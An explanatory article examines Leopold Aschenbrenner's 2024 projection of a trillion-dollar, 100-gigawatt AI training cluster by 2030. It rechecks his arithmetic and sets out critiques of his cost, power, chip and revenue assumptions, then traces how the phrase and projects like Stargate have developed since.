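# The trillion-dollar cluster: Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection of AI computing and what has been built since

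## What Aschenbrenner projected in June 2024 and how he got the numbers

The trillion-dollar cluster is a hypothetical installation for training artificial intelligence (AI) that would cost more than $1 trillion and draw about 100 gigawatts of electricity, over a fifth of what the United States produces. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) projected in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that one would exist by about 2030. The computing that goes into the largest AI models had grown at a fairly steady rate for years, and in the chapter "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster" he assumed it would keep growing at that rate until the end of the decade.

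Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on a team that looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) introduces him as the founder of an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, so he had a financial stake in the outcome. In his essay, he also mentions the leveraged bet he made on the chip maker Nvidia in early 2023.

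A training cluster is a large set of AI chips on one network that can train a single model together. It is narrower than an AI data center, which is a building or campus full of AI chips that may be running many unrelated jobs, and narrower still than a company's whole stock of chips. By Aschenbrenner's account, Meta bought 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips but had only about 45,000 of them in its largest training clusters. Most of the rest ran finished models for users, which is called inference.

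Aschenbrenner measures the size of a cluster in H100-equivalents. The H100 was the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and a newer chip that is twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. He measures growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power plants.

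A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity use or production, and a large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of electricity. Drawing 1 GW for a full year uses 8.76 TWh, so a 10 GW cluster would use 87.6 TWh a year, a little less than the 92 TWh that Aschenbrenner gives for Washington state.

### The talk before the essay

Aschenbrenner presents the phrase "trillion-dollar cluster" as one already circulating in San Francisco. His opening lines say that over the previous year the "talk of the town" had moved from $10 billion clusters to $100 billion clusters and then to trillion-dollar ones, and he lists local gossip among his sources. Axios calls the essay a synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. Aschenbrenner added a year, a chip count and a power demand. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released the same day as the essay, the podcaster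 Dwarkesh Patel began by asking him to explain the trillion-dollar cluster.

Some of the talk had reached the press. In March 2024 The Information reported that executives at Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a supercomputer in the United States called Stargate. It would have millions of specialized chips and cost up to $100 billion, a hundred times as much as some of the biggest data centers then running. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024) relayed the story, giving a launch date of 2028 and noting that OpenAI had not immediately commented. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly plan to build a $100 billion AI supercomputer* added that a $10 billion machine would come first, in 2026, and that expanding Stargate by 2030 could require up to 5 GW. Microsoft's decision to go ahead would depend partly on whether OpenAI could make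 its AI much more capable.

The month before, the Wall Street Journal had reported an even larger number. Its story, whose opening OODA Loop (2024) reproduces, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking to investors about a project to expand the world's chip-making capacity and its ability to power AI. One source put the sum at $5 trillion to $7 trillion. The investor Sam Lessin called the whole thing "showmanship" (Fortune, 2024). According to Palazzolo, in *No, Sam Altman Isn't Raising Trillions of Dollars For Chips*, Altman had told people privately that the figure was the total that all participants in such a venture would have to invest in real estate, power and chip manufacturing over a period of years. Fierce Electronics recounts that Altman then denied on stage at an Intel event that he had said $7 trillion would be necessary, and attributed the number to an anonymous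 source.

Aschenbrenner mentions Altman's reported $7 trillion figure and remarks that it seems less crazy once one runs the numbers. That figure was for a whole industry's factories, land and power plants, so it is better compared with the same chapter's separate forecast of yearly AI investment worldwide, and it doesn't support the projection of a trillion-dollar cluster.

Aschenbrenner had been thinking about clusters this large relative to the economy before he extended any trend line to one. He recalls that he and some colleagues used to build theoretical economic models of the path to AGI. These often included an "AI wakeup", when the world notices how powerful the systems are and spends accordingly, until several percent of GDP goes into the largest training runs. He dates the real wakeup to 2023. He also puts $1 trillion at about 3% of US GDP, so a trillion-dollar cluster paid for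 in a single year would take roughly the share of GDP that the largest training runs reached in those models.

### From 10,000 chips to 100 million

The calculation starts with GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released in 2023. Outside analysts estimated that OpenAI had used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. An H100 does the work of two or three A100s, so that cluster comes to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Aschenbrenner then adds one OOM every two years:

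| Year | Growth since GPT-4 | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | His comparison for the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | about 10,000 | about $500 million | about 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | +1 OOM | about 100,000 | billions | about 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | +2 OOMs | about 1 million | tens of billions | about 1 GW | the Hoover Dam, or a large reactor |
| 2028 | +3 OOMs | about 10 million | hundreds of billions | about 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
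| 2030 | +4 OOMs | about 100 million | over $1 trillion | about 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

Aschenbrenner's rate of half an OOM a year comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training compute for the leading systems had grown at about that pace for 15 years. It grew faster between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4, rising on Epoch's estimates by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000, or close to a full OOM a year. Aschenbrenner did not use this faster rate. He treats part of the rise as a one-off, because GPT-2 was a small experiment and GPT-3 took up an entire existing data center, whereas every later model has needed a new and bigger cluster.

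Eight years at half an OOM a year is four OOMs, a factor of 10,000:

10,000 H100-equivalents × 10^(0.5 × 8) = 100 million H100-equivalents

At 1 kilowatt each, 100 million H100-equivalents draw 100 GW. Running for all 8,760 hours of a year, they would use 876 TWh, or 20.6% of the roughly 4,250 TWh of electricity the US produces annually.

The arithmetic is right, but the result is very sensitive to the growth rate. If growth is 0.4 OOM a year instead of 0.5, the 2030 cluster has 16 million H100-equivalents and draws 16 GW, about a sixth of the headline figure. Nobody measures the trend precisely enough to rule out the lower rate, and a modest slowdown in the later years would have the same effect.

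Aschenbrenner also uses Epoch's trend, which is in operations, to project a number of chips, without explaining the step. A developer can increase operations without enlarging the cluster, by training for longer or keeping the chips busier. Operations and chips therefore grow at the same rate only if training runs stay about as long and use the hardware about as efficiently.

An H100 alone uses 700 watts, and cooling, networking and storage bring the total to about 1,400 watts, according to an estimate Aschenbrenner cited from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. He rounded this down to 1,000 watts to allow for some gain in efficiency, and used that figure in every row of the table. At 1,400 watts, the 2030 cluster would need 140 GW, or 29% of US electricity production. He expected little further improvement because he thought designers had already made the easy gains, by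 specializing chips for AI and doing the arithmetic with fewer digits, which left only slow progress in chip manufacturing.

He adds that if a breakthrough in efficiency came, he would expect developers to use the same amount of power and get more computing out of it. This treats the 100 GW as an amount developers will use however efficient the chips are, whereas in his table it is the number of chips multiplied by the power per chip. Nothing in the derivation shows that developers would keep their power use fixed. Someone who expects efficiency to improve fivefold by 2030 can accept every other step and arrive at 20 GW.

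Aschenbrenner points to four signs that the trend was holding: Amazon's purchase of a 1 GW data center campus beside a nuclear plant, a rumored cluster in Kuwait with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, Meta's 350,000 chips, and the Stargate report. The Kuwaiti and Meta examples are weaker evidence, because the first was only a rumor and Meta, as he says in a footnote, had spread its chips over many jobs. The Stargate report is the most interesting because it can be compared with particular rows of his projections. The $10 billion machine in 2026 and the $100 billion Stargate in 2028 are both at the bottom of his cost ranges for those years. Stargate's reported power of up to 5 GW by 2030 is half of what he projects for 2028 and a twentieth of what he projects for 2030. When Patel asked whether Stargate meant 1 GW or 10, Aschenbrenner said he did not know, but argued from the cost that it was on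 something like the 10 GW scale.

A key uncertainty for Aschenbrenner is whether developers can split a cluster among many sites, because finding 10 GW for the 2028 cluster would be much easier across a hundred locations. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* has since analyzed a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Epoch expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they spread training over such distances. Under the definition of a training cluster given above, the dozen sites in Epoch's example would count as one cluster while they trained one model together.

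### Where the trillion comes from

The cost column begins at $500 million, though many readers in 2024 would have expected $100 million, the usual figure for what GPT-4 cost to train. Aschenbrenner explains that the lower figure is only the price of renting the chips for about three months of training. A developer that wants one of the world's largest clusters can't rent it for three months, because no owner has one standing idle, so somebody has to build it. The developer also needs the cluster for much more than the final run, including trial experiments, failed runs and other models.

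He estimates the cost of building the cluster in two ways. First, he prices 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour each for two to three years, which gives $440 million to $660 million. Second, he prices 10,000 H100-equivalents at $25,000 each and doubles the total, because chips make up about half the cost of a cluster and the rest goes to networking, cooling, buildings, power and staff. This gives $500 million, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent.

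Counting the cost of building the cluster rather than renting it makes every figure in the projection five times larger. Starting from the rental figure of $100 million, the same growth steps lead to about $200 billion in 2030 instead of $1 trillion. The building cost is the right measure for Aschenbrenner's purpose, which is to estimate how much capital somebody must find. But the trillion dollars is not the cost of training one model, because the chips would be used for other work for years afterwards.

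Multiply $500 million by 10,000 and the answer is $5 trillion. To get down to $1 trillion, each dollar must buy five times as much computing in 2030 as it did at the start. In the appendix Aschenbrenner writes that an improvement of "something like" 35% a year would do it, without saying how many years he is counting. Six years at that rate give a factor of 6.1 and eight years give 11, so the result depends a good deal on the starting date:

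| Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Years of gain | Total gain | Cost of 100 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1 | $5 trillion |
| 26% (tenfold in a decade) | 6 | 4.0 | $1.25 trillion |
| 26% (tenfold in a decade) | 8 | 6.3 | $0.79 trillion |
| 35% | 6 | 6.1 | $0.83 trillion |
| 35% | 8 | 11.0 | $0.45 trillion |

Six years, counted from 2024, is the better reading. The $25,000 in his second estimate is the price of an H100, a chip of 2023 and 2024, so it already reflects the improvement over the A100, and counting from 2022 would include that improvement twice. The 2028 row also supports this reading. Ten million H100-equivalents at $50,000 each would cost $500 billion, and four years of improvement at 35% would reduce that to about $150 billion. This is consistent with the "hundreds of billions" in the table and the "couple of hundred billion" that he gave Patel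 for a 10 GW cluster. Six years of improvement would reduce it to $83 billion, which is too low for either description.

The 35% itself is harder to defend from his own text. He writes that computing per dollar had improved less than tenfold over the previous decade for the top chips, which is under 26% a year, and that he expects the pace to slow, if anything. At 26% for six years, the cluster costs $1.25 trillion. He also expects construction to become more expensive, because the builders would have to pay for new power plants up front instead of using old ones that were already paid off. Both points raise the estimate above $0.83 trillion, so "over $1 trillion" is a fair rounding. If the cluster has 100 million H100-equivalents, the price is right to within a factor of two or so, but the number of chips is less certain.

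Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion cluster would draw 100 GW only if, as he assumes, chips get cheaper but no more power-efficient. Between the first and last rows of the table, the cost of an H100-equivalent falls from $50,000 to $10,000 while its power stays at a kilowatt, so the cost of a gigawatt of cluster falls from $50 billion to $10 billion by 2030. If chips instead improve per watt about as fast as they improve per dollar, the cost of a gigawatt hardly falls, and $1 trillion buys closer to 20 GW than 100.

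### How firmly he meant it

Aschenbrenner describes the table as rough, back-of-the-envelope work, and says it would be well within the margin of error if $1 trillion bought 4.5 OOMs of growth instead of 4, about three times as much computing. He is also less confident about the later rows. In an earlier chapter he calls growth of 2 OOMs over GPT-4 "very likely" by the end of 2027, and growth nearer 3 OOMs, a cluster of $100 billion or more, only plausible by then. The table puts the 2-OOM growth in 2026, a year sooner. He is less consistent about the last row. In the chapter's summary he says the industry is "headed to" clusters of over $1 trillion by the end of the decade, but some pages later such a cluster "seems on the table", and he told Patel that it would "take a bit more acceleration", which suggests that continuing the trend would not be enough. He suggests that building it might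 take a national consortium.

Aschenbrenner did not think AGI depended on the trillion-dollar cluster. He considered it pretty likely that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would be enough, and told Patel that his best guess was one in the 10 GW range, the size he projected for 2028. (His table lists the cost of the 2028 cluster as hundreds of billions, so the two statements agree only loosely.) He expected progress from other sources besides bigger clusters. He estimated that better algorithms were adding another half an order of magnitude a year to what a given amount of computing could achieve. He also counted gains from what he calls "unhobbling", which means giving models tools, time to reason and other means of using abilities they already had. AGI could therefore arrive roughly on his schedule even if nobody built the 2030 cluster. He thought the trillion-dollar cluster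 might be used to train and run superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, or to reach AGI if that turned out to be harder than he expected.

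## The 2024 argument that it could be paid for and powered, and its critics

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner also forecasts the world's total annual investment in AI computing. This includes every company's chips, for both training and inference, and the buildings and power plants they need. The trillion-dollar cluster would be one purchase within this total.

| Year | World AI investment that year | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | Their power, as a share of US electricity production | Share of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge output |
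|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | about $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | about 25% |
| 2028 | about $2 trillion | about 100 million | 20% | about 100% |
| 2030 | about $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | four times over |

TSMC is the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. US electricity is included only for scale, since many of the data centers would be abroad. The figures in the power column match the demand from a single year's chip shipments, at 1 kilowatt per chip. If older chips stayed switched on, total demand could be nearly double that.

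In this forecast, total investment in dollars doubles every year, while the computing power of the largest cluster roughly triples. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to consolidation, with a few leading labs taking a growing share of the world's chips. On his figures, the largest cluster holds 1–2% of a year's shipments in 2024 and 10% in 2028. But if computing per dollar improved by 35% a year, as his cluster projection requires, twice the money would buy 2.7 times the computing, and consolidation would explain much less of the difference. His second table leaves out that improvement between 2024 and 2028, with an H100-equivalent costing about $20,000 in both years.

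### Revenue

Aschenbrenner thinks companies will keep building as long as they expect the returns to justify it. His main evidence is OpenAI's run rate (its current revenue scaled up to a full year), which reportedly rose from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. If it kept doubling every six months, it would reach about $10 billion by early 2025. He then projects that a big technology company, such as Google or Microsoft, will reach a $100 billion run rate from AI by mid-2026.

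His date is too early even if revenue doubles every six months, as he assumed. Growing fiftyfold takes 5.6 doublings, or 34 months, so revenue that started growing from its February 2024 level would get there in December 2026. He also based the growth rate on just two figures for one startup. His other argument for $100 billion is better. Microsoft Office had about 350 million paid subscribers, and if a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would collect $140 billion a year. The add-on would be worth that price to an average worker if it saved a few hours a month.

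David Cahn argued the opposite in Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question*, which the venture capital firm published the same month. He starts from Nvidia's expected yearly sales, about $150 billion if one works back from his total, and doubles them twice:

$150 billion × 2 (chips are half the cost of a data center) × 2 (whoever sells the final product needs a 50% gross margin) = $600 billion

He credits against this $10 billion a year each in new AI revenue for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5 billion each for six other companies, which he calls generous. With a few more companies added, a shortfall of about $500 billion remains. OpenAI, by far the largest seller of AI products among the startups, had revenue of $3.4 billion a year, slightly ahead of Aschenbrenner's doubling but less than 1% of the shortfall.

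Cahn's $600 billion is the revenue that one year's purchases must earn over time, not necessarily within that year. If companies keep buying at the same rate, though, revenue must eventually reach $600 billion a year. Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2030 is much harder to justify by the same test. His $8 trillion already includes buildings and power, so only Cahn's second doubling applies, which brings the required revenue to $16 trillion. The world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024). The trillion-dollar cluster by itself would need to earn only $2 trillion over its life.

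In *Gen AI*, a June 2024 Goldman Sachs report, Nathan and Grimberg (2024) asked whether AI could produce returns on anything like this scale. They interviewed Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, who expected the buildout to cost over $1 trillion within several years and asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He argued that the early internet had been cheaper than what it replaced, whereas his team had found that AI could update their company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost.

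In the same report, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only 0.9% to US GDP over the decade. He calculated that about 20% of work tasks are exposed to AI and that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks, with average labor savings of 27% on the automated tasks. Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, replied that AI would eventually automate 25% of tasks and create new ones, adding 6.1% to GDP by 2034. Those two assumptions account for more than 80% of the gap between their productivity estimates.

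Even Briggs's figure is too low to support Aschenbrenner's total. In an economy of roughly $27.5 trillion, the size Aschenbrenner's own comparisons imply, 6.1% is about $1.7 trillion a year. A forecast of $8 trillion a year depends on AI that substitutes for workers across much of the economy, which Aschenbrenner expects. He describes a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could take on like a new colleague, and notes that white-collar wages worldwide total tens of trillions of dollars. Acemoglu and Briggs were both estimating the effects of AI much closer to that of 2024. Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that companies may be slow to fit weaker systems into their work, which would delay the revenue.

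Covello has since given up part of his case. *At some point you've got to make money* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June 2026 that he called consumer adoption "magnificent" and far beyond what he had expected. He still thought that companies adopting AI were, in many ways, losing more money on it than two years before. His more optimistic colleague George Lee expected the world to spend $7 trillion to $8 trillion on AI infrastructure in total, as much as Aschenbrenner projected for 2030 alone. Lee thought only new economic activity could pay for it.

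### Railways, telecoms and moon landings

Aschenbrenner used historical examples to argue that an economy can spend on this scale. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took 0.4% of US GDP, or about $100 billion a year in today's economy. He thought AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, more than seven times as large a share of GDP. Telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars between 1996 and 2001, so AI companies would be spending about as much in one year as telecoms companies did in six.

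Aschenbrenner's closest precedent is British railways. Private investment in them from 1841 to 1850 totaled about 40% of British GDP, equivalent to $11 trillion over a decade in the United States now. That averages 4% of GDP a year, more than the 3% his 2027 forecast requires. The $8 trillion forecast for 2030 has no such precedent, because it is about 29% of US GDP. The only comparisons on his list that reach this level are China's total investment, at over 40% of GDP, and borrowing during the world wars. He claims precedent only for $1 trillion a year, and says that $10 trillion would start to be plausible if AGI had greatly raised economic growth.

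The railway and telecom booms are awkward examples for an argument about returns. Cahn agrees that the trains and their passengers came eventually, but points out that speculative booms destroy a lot of capital. The Goldman analyst Eric Sheridan told Nathan and Grimberg that in the first internet boom, the stock market peaked in March 2000 and returns on capital turned positive only around the end of that decade. Investors built those networks anyway, so the precedents do support the claim that a huge buildout can happen before anyone knows whether it will pay.

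Precedents such as the railways are less help in judging several buildouts in a row. To reach a trillion-dollar cluster from the largest ones of 2024, developers must scale up tenfold three times, and a crash after any of these steps could end the sequence. Chips also lose more value during a pause than railways do. Sequoia Capital argues that because Nvidia keeps releasing better chips, one bought today may be worth little in three or four years. The owner of a railway line can also charge for the only route between two cities, while computing sold by the hour is closer to a commodity.

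Kash Rangan, another Goldman analyst, thought this boom safer than the one in the late 1990s because established companies with plenty of cash and cheap borrowing were leading it. His reply is persuasive for the spending of 2024 but weaker for 2028, when Aschenbrenner's total is $2 trillion. Aschenbrenner puts the big technology companies' revenue at roughly $100 billion to $300 billion each, so four of them at the top of that range would take in $1.2 trillion. They would need fast growth or a lot of outside money, and he expects them to sell bonds worth hundreds of billions.

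### Gas

Aschenbrenner thought power was probably the largest constraint on supply. US electricity generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade, and a new nuclear plant takes about ten years to build. He proposed using natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale around Pennsylvania was producing about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day, enough to run almost 150 GW of ordinary generators or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which also make electricity from their exhaust heat.

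Aschenbrenner estimated that a 100 GW cluster would need 1,200 new natural gas wells, each producing 0.01 billion cubic feet a day. Forty rigs, each drilling three wells a month, could drill them in ten months. The power plants would cost about $100 billion, at under $1,000 per kilowatt, and he thought combined-cycle plants could be built in about two years.

Two of these numbers are too low. By his own conversion rates, 100 GW needs 14 billion cubic feet of gas a day in combined-cycle plants and 24 billion in ordinary generators, which means 1,400 to 2,400 wells rather than 1,200. He also says two new wells a month would replace the gas used up, but each well yields about 20 billion cubic feet over its lifetime, so replacing even the 12 billion a day that 1,200 wells produce would take 18 new wells a month. Neither mistake weakens his argument much, because the same 40 rigs could drill 2,400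 wells in 20 months, and the Marcellus had about 80 rigs at work in 2019.

The power plants would also be affordable. Epoch AI estimates that a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture equipment. At those prices, 100 GW of capacity would add $90 billion to $250 billion to the cost of a trillion-dollar project.

The main difficulty is time. The United States added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, or 25 GW a year, and at that pace, adding 100 GW would take four years. New plants also need pipelines and, unless they are built beside the data center, a connection to the grid. Epoch put the average wait for a connection at five years and the time to complete a transmission line at about ten. Brian Janous, Microsoft's former vice president of energy, told Nathan and Grimberg that if money could solve the problem, the technology companies would already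 have solved it.

Aschenbrenner said that building enough turbines would be harder than drilling but still doable, and his two-year construction estimate assumes that the turbines are available. According to Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, waiting times for the largest gas turbines later reached six years, and manufacturers sold out their production through 2027. Dubach rightly counts the power shortage as a successful prediction, but the six-year wait is also the best evidence against the 2030 date. A developer who joined a six-year queue in 2026 would get its turbines in 2032. Smaller generators arrive sooner but burn more gas for the same electricity. Aschenbrenner regarded the remaining barriers, mainly climate commitments and slow permits, as self-made, but changing the law would not by itself supply the turbines.

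### Chips

He expected chips to be less of a problem than power, because AI used so little of TSMC's capacity. TSMC makes chips on round slices of silicon called wafers, each of which holds about 35 H100s. It could process around 250,000 wafers a month on its two most advanced lines, enough for 105 million H100s a year. That would just about supply the trillion-dollar cluster, if those lines made no chips for phones or anything else.

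In 2024, packaging and memory were tighter limits than making the processors themselves. TSMC had to join each processor to its high-bandwidth memory, in a step called advanced packaging. This memory, made of stacked chips that can feed data to a processor very quickly, was also scarce, and only three companies made it. Goldman's analysts expected TSMC's packaging capacity to grow from 144,000 wafers in 2023 to 600,000 in 2025, and the memory shortage to shrink from 3% of demand in 2024 to 1% in 2026. They treated both as problems of the next few years, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that these parts are comparatively easy to scale.

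Aschenbrenner was more worried that TSMC would not try to expand enough. A large new factory costs about $20 billion, and he thought TSMC would need dozens of them, which together with memory and packaging could cost over $1 trillion. TSMC was forecasting that demand for AI servers would grow 50% a year. Growth at that rate would be about 11-fold over six years, while the annual doubling he projected would be 64-fold. TSMC would have to build most of the extra capacity at its own risk, years before the orders came in.

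### Epoch AI's test of the limits

Epoch AI's study was the most thorough numerical check of the period. Its researchers asked whether training compute could go on growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would mean a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's. They took four possible bottlenecks one at a time, put a range on each input and used a simulation to estimate the largest run that each bottleneck would allow:

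| Bottleneck | What they expected to be available by 2030 | Largest run, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 500–15,000 |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 1,000–100,000 |
| Chips for one developer's training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 5,000–250,000 |
| Training data | text, images and video | 3,000–10 million |
| Latency | up to nine months of training | 150,000–5 million |

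Latency is the delay while chips pass results to one another. Many steps in training have to happen in order, so beyond some size a training run can't finish in a reasonable time, however many chips it uses. Power would limit training runs long before latency did.

The researchers also estimated how much power a training run spread across many sites could use. They expected US data center capacity to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW, with 60 GW going to other uses and 30 GW left for AI. The largest company might hold a third of that 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run, which gives about 8 GW. The 80% looks high, because Epoch AI's later *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training* describes AI's power demand as split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. If the company put a third of its share into the run instead, the run would get a little over 3 GW.

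Epoch's central estimate is a twelfth of Aschenbrenner's 100 GW, and the top of its range is less than half of it. Yet Epoch concluded that the trend could continue, because it estimated that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would need only about 6 GW. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24.

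Aschenbrenner gets the same growth entirely by adding chips, so he needs 100 million H100-equivalents at 1 kilowatt each, while Epoch needs almost 20 million at about 0.3 kilowatts each. The trend in training compute therefore doesn't require a 100 GW cluster. It doesn't require a trillion-dollar one either, since Epoch priced its 2030 cluster at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Epoch did not rule out 100 GW. Its researchers assumed that the power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast, and wrote that a developer willing to pay for new plants three to five years ahead could get much more. Their middle estimate for chips was that one developer could train with 100 million H100-equivalents, the same number as in Aschenbrenner's cluster. They left open whether anyone would want to spend the money.

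### The trend line and the author's stake

A trend line shows what people chose to do in the past, but it doesn't explain why they would keep doing it. Each step on this one requires someone to approve a much larger purchase than the last. If OpenAI's revenue had kept doubling every six months from February 2024, it would reach $8 trillion a year in February 2030. Hardly anyone would accept that forecast without asking who the customers were, and forecasts of spending should be questioned in the same way.

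Aschenbrenner argues that growth can continue because investors will pay for each new cluster after seeing the revenue from the last. In 2024 he could test this only on the first steps, at costs from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. He compared revenue with the price of one cluster and left out the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, again found continued growth feasible. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons growth might depart from its past trend. Extrapolating from past growth can't predict any of these.

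Aschenbrenner's investment firm also stood to gain if other investors believed him. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder mentions the firm at the start of *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus, 2024). Aschenbrenner ends his chapter with a hint about Nvidia and TSMC shares, writing that their prices did not come close to reflecting what was coming. Readers who agreed and bought the shares would have helped raise the price of the kind of asset he favored.

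His stake is a reason to check the assumptions, though not all of them favor his case. The revenue date and the number of wells make it look stronger, but he chose the slower of two growth rates for training compute. Conflicts of interest matter more in the outside support he cites. As evidence that others expect similar totals, he cites a forecast by AMD, which sells AI chips, that the market for them will reach $400 billion by 2027.

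## How the phrase came to stand for the whole buildout, and the first checks in 2025

Aschenbrenner made two separate trillion-dollar forecasts, one for total AI investment by 2027 and one for a single cluster by about 2030. Others have used the phrase "trillion-dollar cluster" more loosely, and it can now mean one machine that costs $1 trillion, $1 trillion of spending spread over many sites and companies, or the habit of predicting AI's future by extending trends in computing.

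Few people have used the exact phrase under their own names, and no government official has done so prominently, although the essay did reach Washington. In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2025) credits Aschenbrenner with "outsize influence from Silicon Valley to D.C."

Forecasters betting play money on the trillion-dollar cluster use the phrase most strictly. For the prediction market *$1T AI training cluster before 2031?* to resolve yes, $1 trillion worth of computers, buildings, cooling and networking must train one model together. The computers need not exchange results after every training step, so a cluster spread over several sites could qualify. The test is harder than Aschenbrenner's own in two ways, because the $1 trillion excludes power plants and is the value after depreciation. The odds were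 63% in September 2024 and 65% in February 2026, but with only a couple of dozen traders they are weak evidence. Investors also use the phrase for a single machine. In *The World's Best AI Investor is 23 Years Old*, a Bankless podcast episode about Aschenbrenner's fund, one host summed up the essay partly as a prediction of "the trillion-dollar compute cluster".

Journalists more often attach "trillion-dollar" to spending. In September 2025 OODA Loop's *AI’s trillion-dollar data center bet* applied it to the whole industry's construction deals, and two months later Goldman wrote in *Meet the power broker of the AI age* of Sam Altman's "trillion-dollar data center dreams". Altman himself hoped OpenAI would eventually add a gigawatt of capacity every week at about $20 billion each, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025). At that rate,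 one company would spend $1 trillion a year on construction, across any number of sites.

Aschenbrenner expected total AI investment to reach $1 trillion in 2027, years before any single cluster would cost that much. His largest cluster in 2027 would cost somewhere between the tens of billions of dollars he gives for 2026 and the hundreds of billions he gives for 2028. Stephen Witt was writing about total spending when he said in The New Yorker in November 2026 that Aschenbrenner had predicted AI infrastructure spending would rival the US defense budget by 2027, and that this had happened (quoted in Varun, 2026, *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*). A reader who knows the essay for its trillion-dollar cluster could wrongly conclude that the cluster is nearly finished. An online profile of his fund's stake in CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, wrongly credits him with predicting trillion-dollar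 training clusters by 2027.

The phrase came to stand for extrapolation because Aschenbrenner based his forecast on it. He told Patel that the forecast was "just the continuation of straight lines on a graph", and a year later another writer measured the industry against "the trillion-dollar-cluster curve". Varun uses him to represent the philosophy of the small group in Silicon Valley who expect AGI soon. Someone can hold that philosophy and still expect the cluster to be built in 2035 or not at all.

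### Stargate

In January 2025 OpenAI announced a plan with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years. It called the plan Stargate, the name that The Information had reported in 2024 for a single $100 billion supercomputer. The 2025 plan was for data centers across the United States rather than one larger machine, and its budget averaged up to $125 billion a year.

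Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, said SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that construction had already started and invited him to see it, as Dylan Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025) recount for SemiAnalysis. Both claims could be true, because the partners could start on the first site with a small part of the total. A commentary in Fortune (2025) the day after the announcement compared Stargate with the dot-com boom and noted that the boom had spread its risk over a whole industry.

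The first site was at Abilene, Texas. In September 2025 OpenAI announced five more, which Lockwood lists as Shackelford and Milam counties in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Lordstown in Ohio, and an unnamed place in the Midwest. Fortune (2025) called the project a nationwide backbone for training OpenAI's models, which suggests a single machine. Distance alone would not rule that out, but OpenAI would have to train one model on all the sites at once, and it has not committed to that in the announcements. The sites open in different years, so the first chips will be aging by the time the last ones arrive. OpenAI also needs much of the capacity for inference. At Abilene, Altman said that everything OpenAI was building would still not be enough to meet demand for ChatGPT.

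Abilene and the other sites announced by September came to about 7 GW and more than $400 billion. At that price, $1 trillion would buy roughly 17 GW. Even at the $20 billion per gigawatt Altman hoped for, it would buy only 50 GW. OpenAI's wider agreements with Nvidia, Oracle, SoftBank and others added up to 20 GW, according to *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending*. That total, spread across many sites, is a fifth of the 100 GW Aschenbrenner projected for a single cluster.

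### DeepSeek and cheaper models

In the same month as the Stargate announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Dubach notes that DeepSeek had a fraction of the budget of the leading American developers. If good engineering could replace most of the chips, companies planning giant clusters were about to waste a lot of money.

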